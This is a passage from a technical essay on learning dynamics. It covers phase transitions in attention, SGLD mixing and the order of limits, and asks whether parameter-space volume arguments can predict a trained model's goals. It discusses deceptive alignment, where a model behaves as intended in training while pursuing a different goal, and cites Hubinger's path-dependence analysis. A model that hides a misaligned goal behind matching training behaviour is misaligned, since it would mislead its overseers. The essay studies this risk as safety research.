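As noted earlier, the order of limits matters when training time goes to infinity and noise goes to zero. In the two-state model, when both limits are taken together, the outcome depends on how fast training time grows as noise shrinks. With an energy barrier of height E in nL, the relaxation time grows roughly as exp(E/T). As T goes to zero, a run of exp(c/T) steps therefore reaches equilibrium if c is greater than E and stays in its starting phase if c is smaller.

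*Phase Transitions in Attention*, which raised this point, studies a small attention network that learns to copy the previous token in a sequence of 25 tokens. With softmax attention, which most language models use, the theory predicts two competing solutions in the posterior, one that attends to all tokens equally and one that attends to the previous token. The second takes over abruptly when there are about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, a simplified version, the copying pattern emerges gradually.

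With ten runs at each dataset size, every softmax network that the researchers trained with Adam reached the global minimum, even though the abrupt transition might be expected to trap more runs. The stuck runs that they filtered out were all linear networks. They filtered only on the loss, so they didn't select runs for matching the predicted attention patterns, but they did remove the runs in which the order of limits mattered.

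The study's SGLD samples don't provide an independent check on mixing, because the researchers started each run from a minimum that Adam had found. In principle, SGLD samples eventually stop depending on the starting point, but this may take a very long time. In this theory, the free energy is a fixed function multiplied by 750 at the experimental settings, so a barrier of only 0.05 in that function would slow crossings by a factor of about e³⁷. SGLD could have equilibrated around each minimum without ever moving between the two solutions.

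The softmax runs give more support to posterior predictions. Adam found the favoured phase from ordinary random starts, apparently without having to escape from the other one. In the two-state model, this means p(0) was already close to π.

### Predicting a trained model's goals from volume

Some writers on AI risk try to predict what goals a trained model will have from how simple each goal is, or from how much of parameter space implements it. Suppose two models behave identically in training, one because it has the intended goal and the other because it has a different goal that happens to call for the same behaviour. These writers argue that if the second kind of model takes up far more of parameter space, training will probably produce it.

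If the prior is even and the losses are equal, a phase with a larger volume has a larger share of the posterior. Concluding that training will probably end in that phase also requires premise 4, that training lasts long enough to reach equilibrium, or some other reason why runs would divide among phases in proportion to volume.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, drew a related distinction between high and low path dependence in a 2022 post, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Under high path dependence, training runs can end with very different models, depending on what each model learns first. Under low path dependence, runs end with essentially the same kind of model whatever happens early on. Hubinger analyzes the two cases separately, and in the low case he relies on general biases of the training process, such as a bias toward simplicity.

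Mixing produces low path dependence, because a mixed sampler's state no longer depends on where it started. But low path dependence does not imply mixing. In the two-state example, 20 runs would usually all end in phase B, although 99% of the posterior is in A. The runs would look like a clear case of low path dependence, yet an argument from volume would wrongly predict A. To support such an argument, experimenters would have to show that runs converge on the phase with the larger volume.

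Predictions based on volume can also be correct when the outcome of each run depends heavily on its path, as in the spiked matrix models with a symmetric start. But no such symmetry determines how runs divide between models with different goals.

### Can early training favour large volumes without mixing?

Defenders of volume arguments can reasonably reply that training may not need to mix if, as Mingard and colleagues suggest, more starting points lead to solutions with far more volume. The softmax attention runs also fit this idea.

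The reply replaces premise 4 with a claim about basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which training reaches each solution. A basin's volume is different from the volume of the low-loss region at its bottom. In 1,000 dimensions, a low-loss region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume, but the number of starting points that lead to it need not be close to 21,000 times greater. A volume argument is therefore more convincing when the difference in volume is enormous and comes mostly from the region that early training passes through.

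Mingard and colleagues' evidence is also only indirectly relevant to goals, because it comes from ordinary test inputs. Two goals that fit the training data equally well lead to different behavior mainly in unusual situations.

Early training may favour some goals for reasons unrelated to their final volume. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the others. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it learned to head for the top-left region and pass through the cheese if possible. It learned to go straight to the cheese, wherever it was, only later.

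At each change, the agent's regret (how much less reward it earned than the best policy would) fell and the estimated λ rose. Elliott and colleagues derive a free-energy formula for a Gibbs posterior over policies, which predicts this progression from simple policies to complex ones as data accumulate. They conclude that trained agents are not necessarily optimal. However, their posterior is an idealised model of learning, and they do not prove that SGD samples from it. Ordinary gradient descent could produce the same order if the simpler policy is quicker to learn.

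If training had stopped in the second phase, the agent would have kept going to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This agent left that phase because going to the corner lost reward in many training episodes, so the gradient could correct it. When two goals lead to exactly the same behaviour in training, they have equal loss and no gradient favours either. A run can then change goals only by drifting through low-loss parameters or by crossing a barrier. In the earlier toy model with two valleys of equal loss, this drift took hundreds of thousands of steps or more, and it slows further as the learning rate decays. Volume arguments are most attractive when the loss can't separate two goals, but that is also when training does the least to move a run away from the goal it found first.
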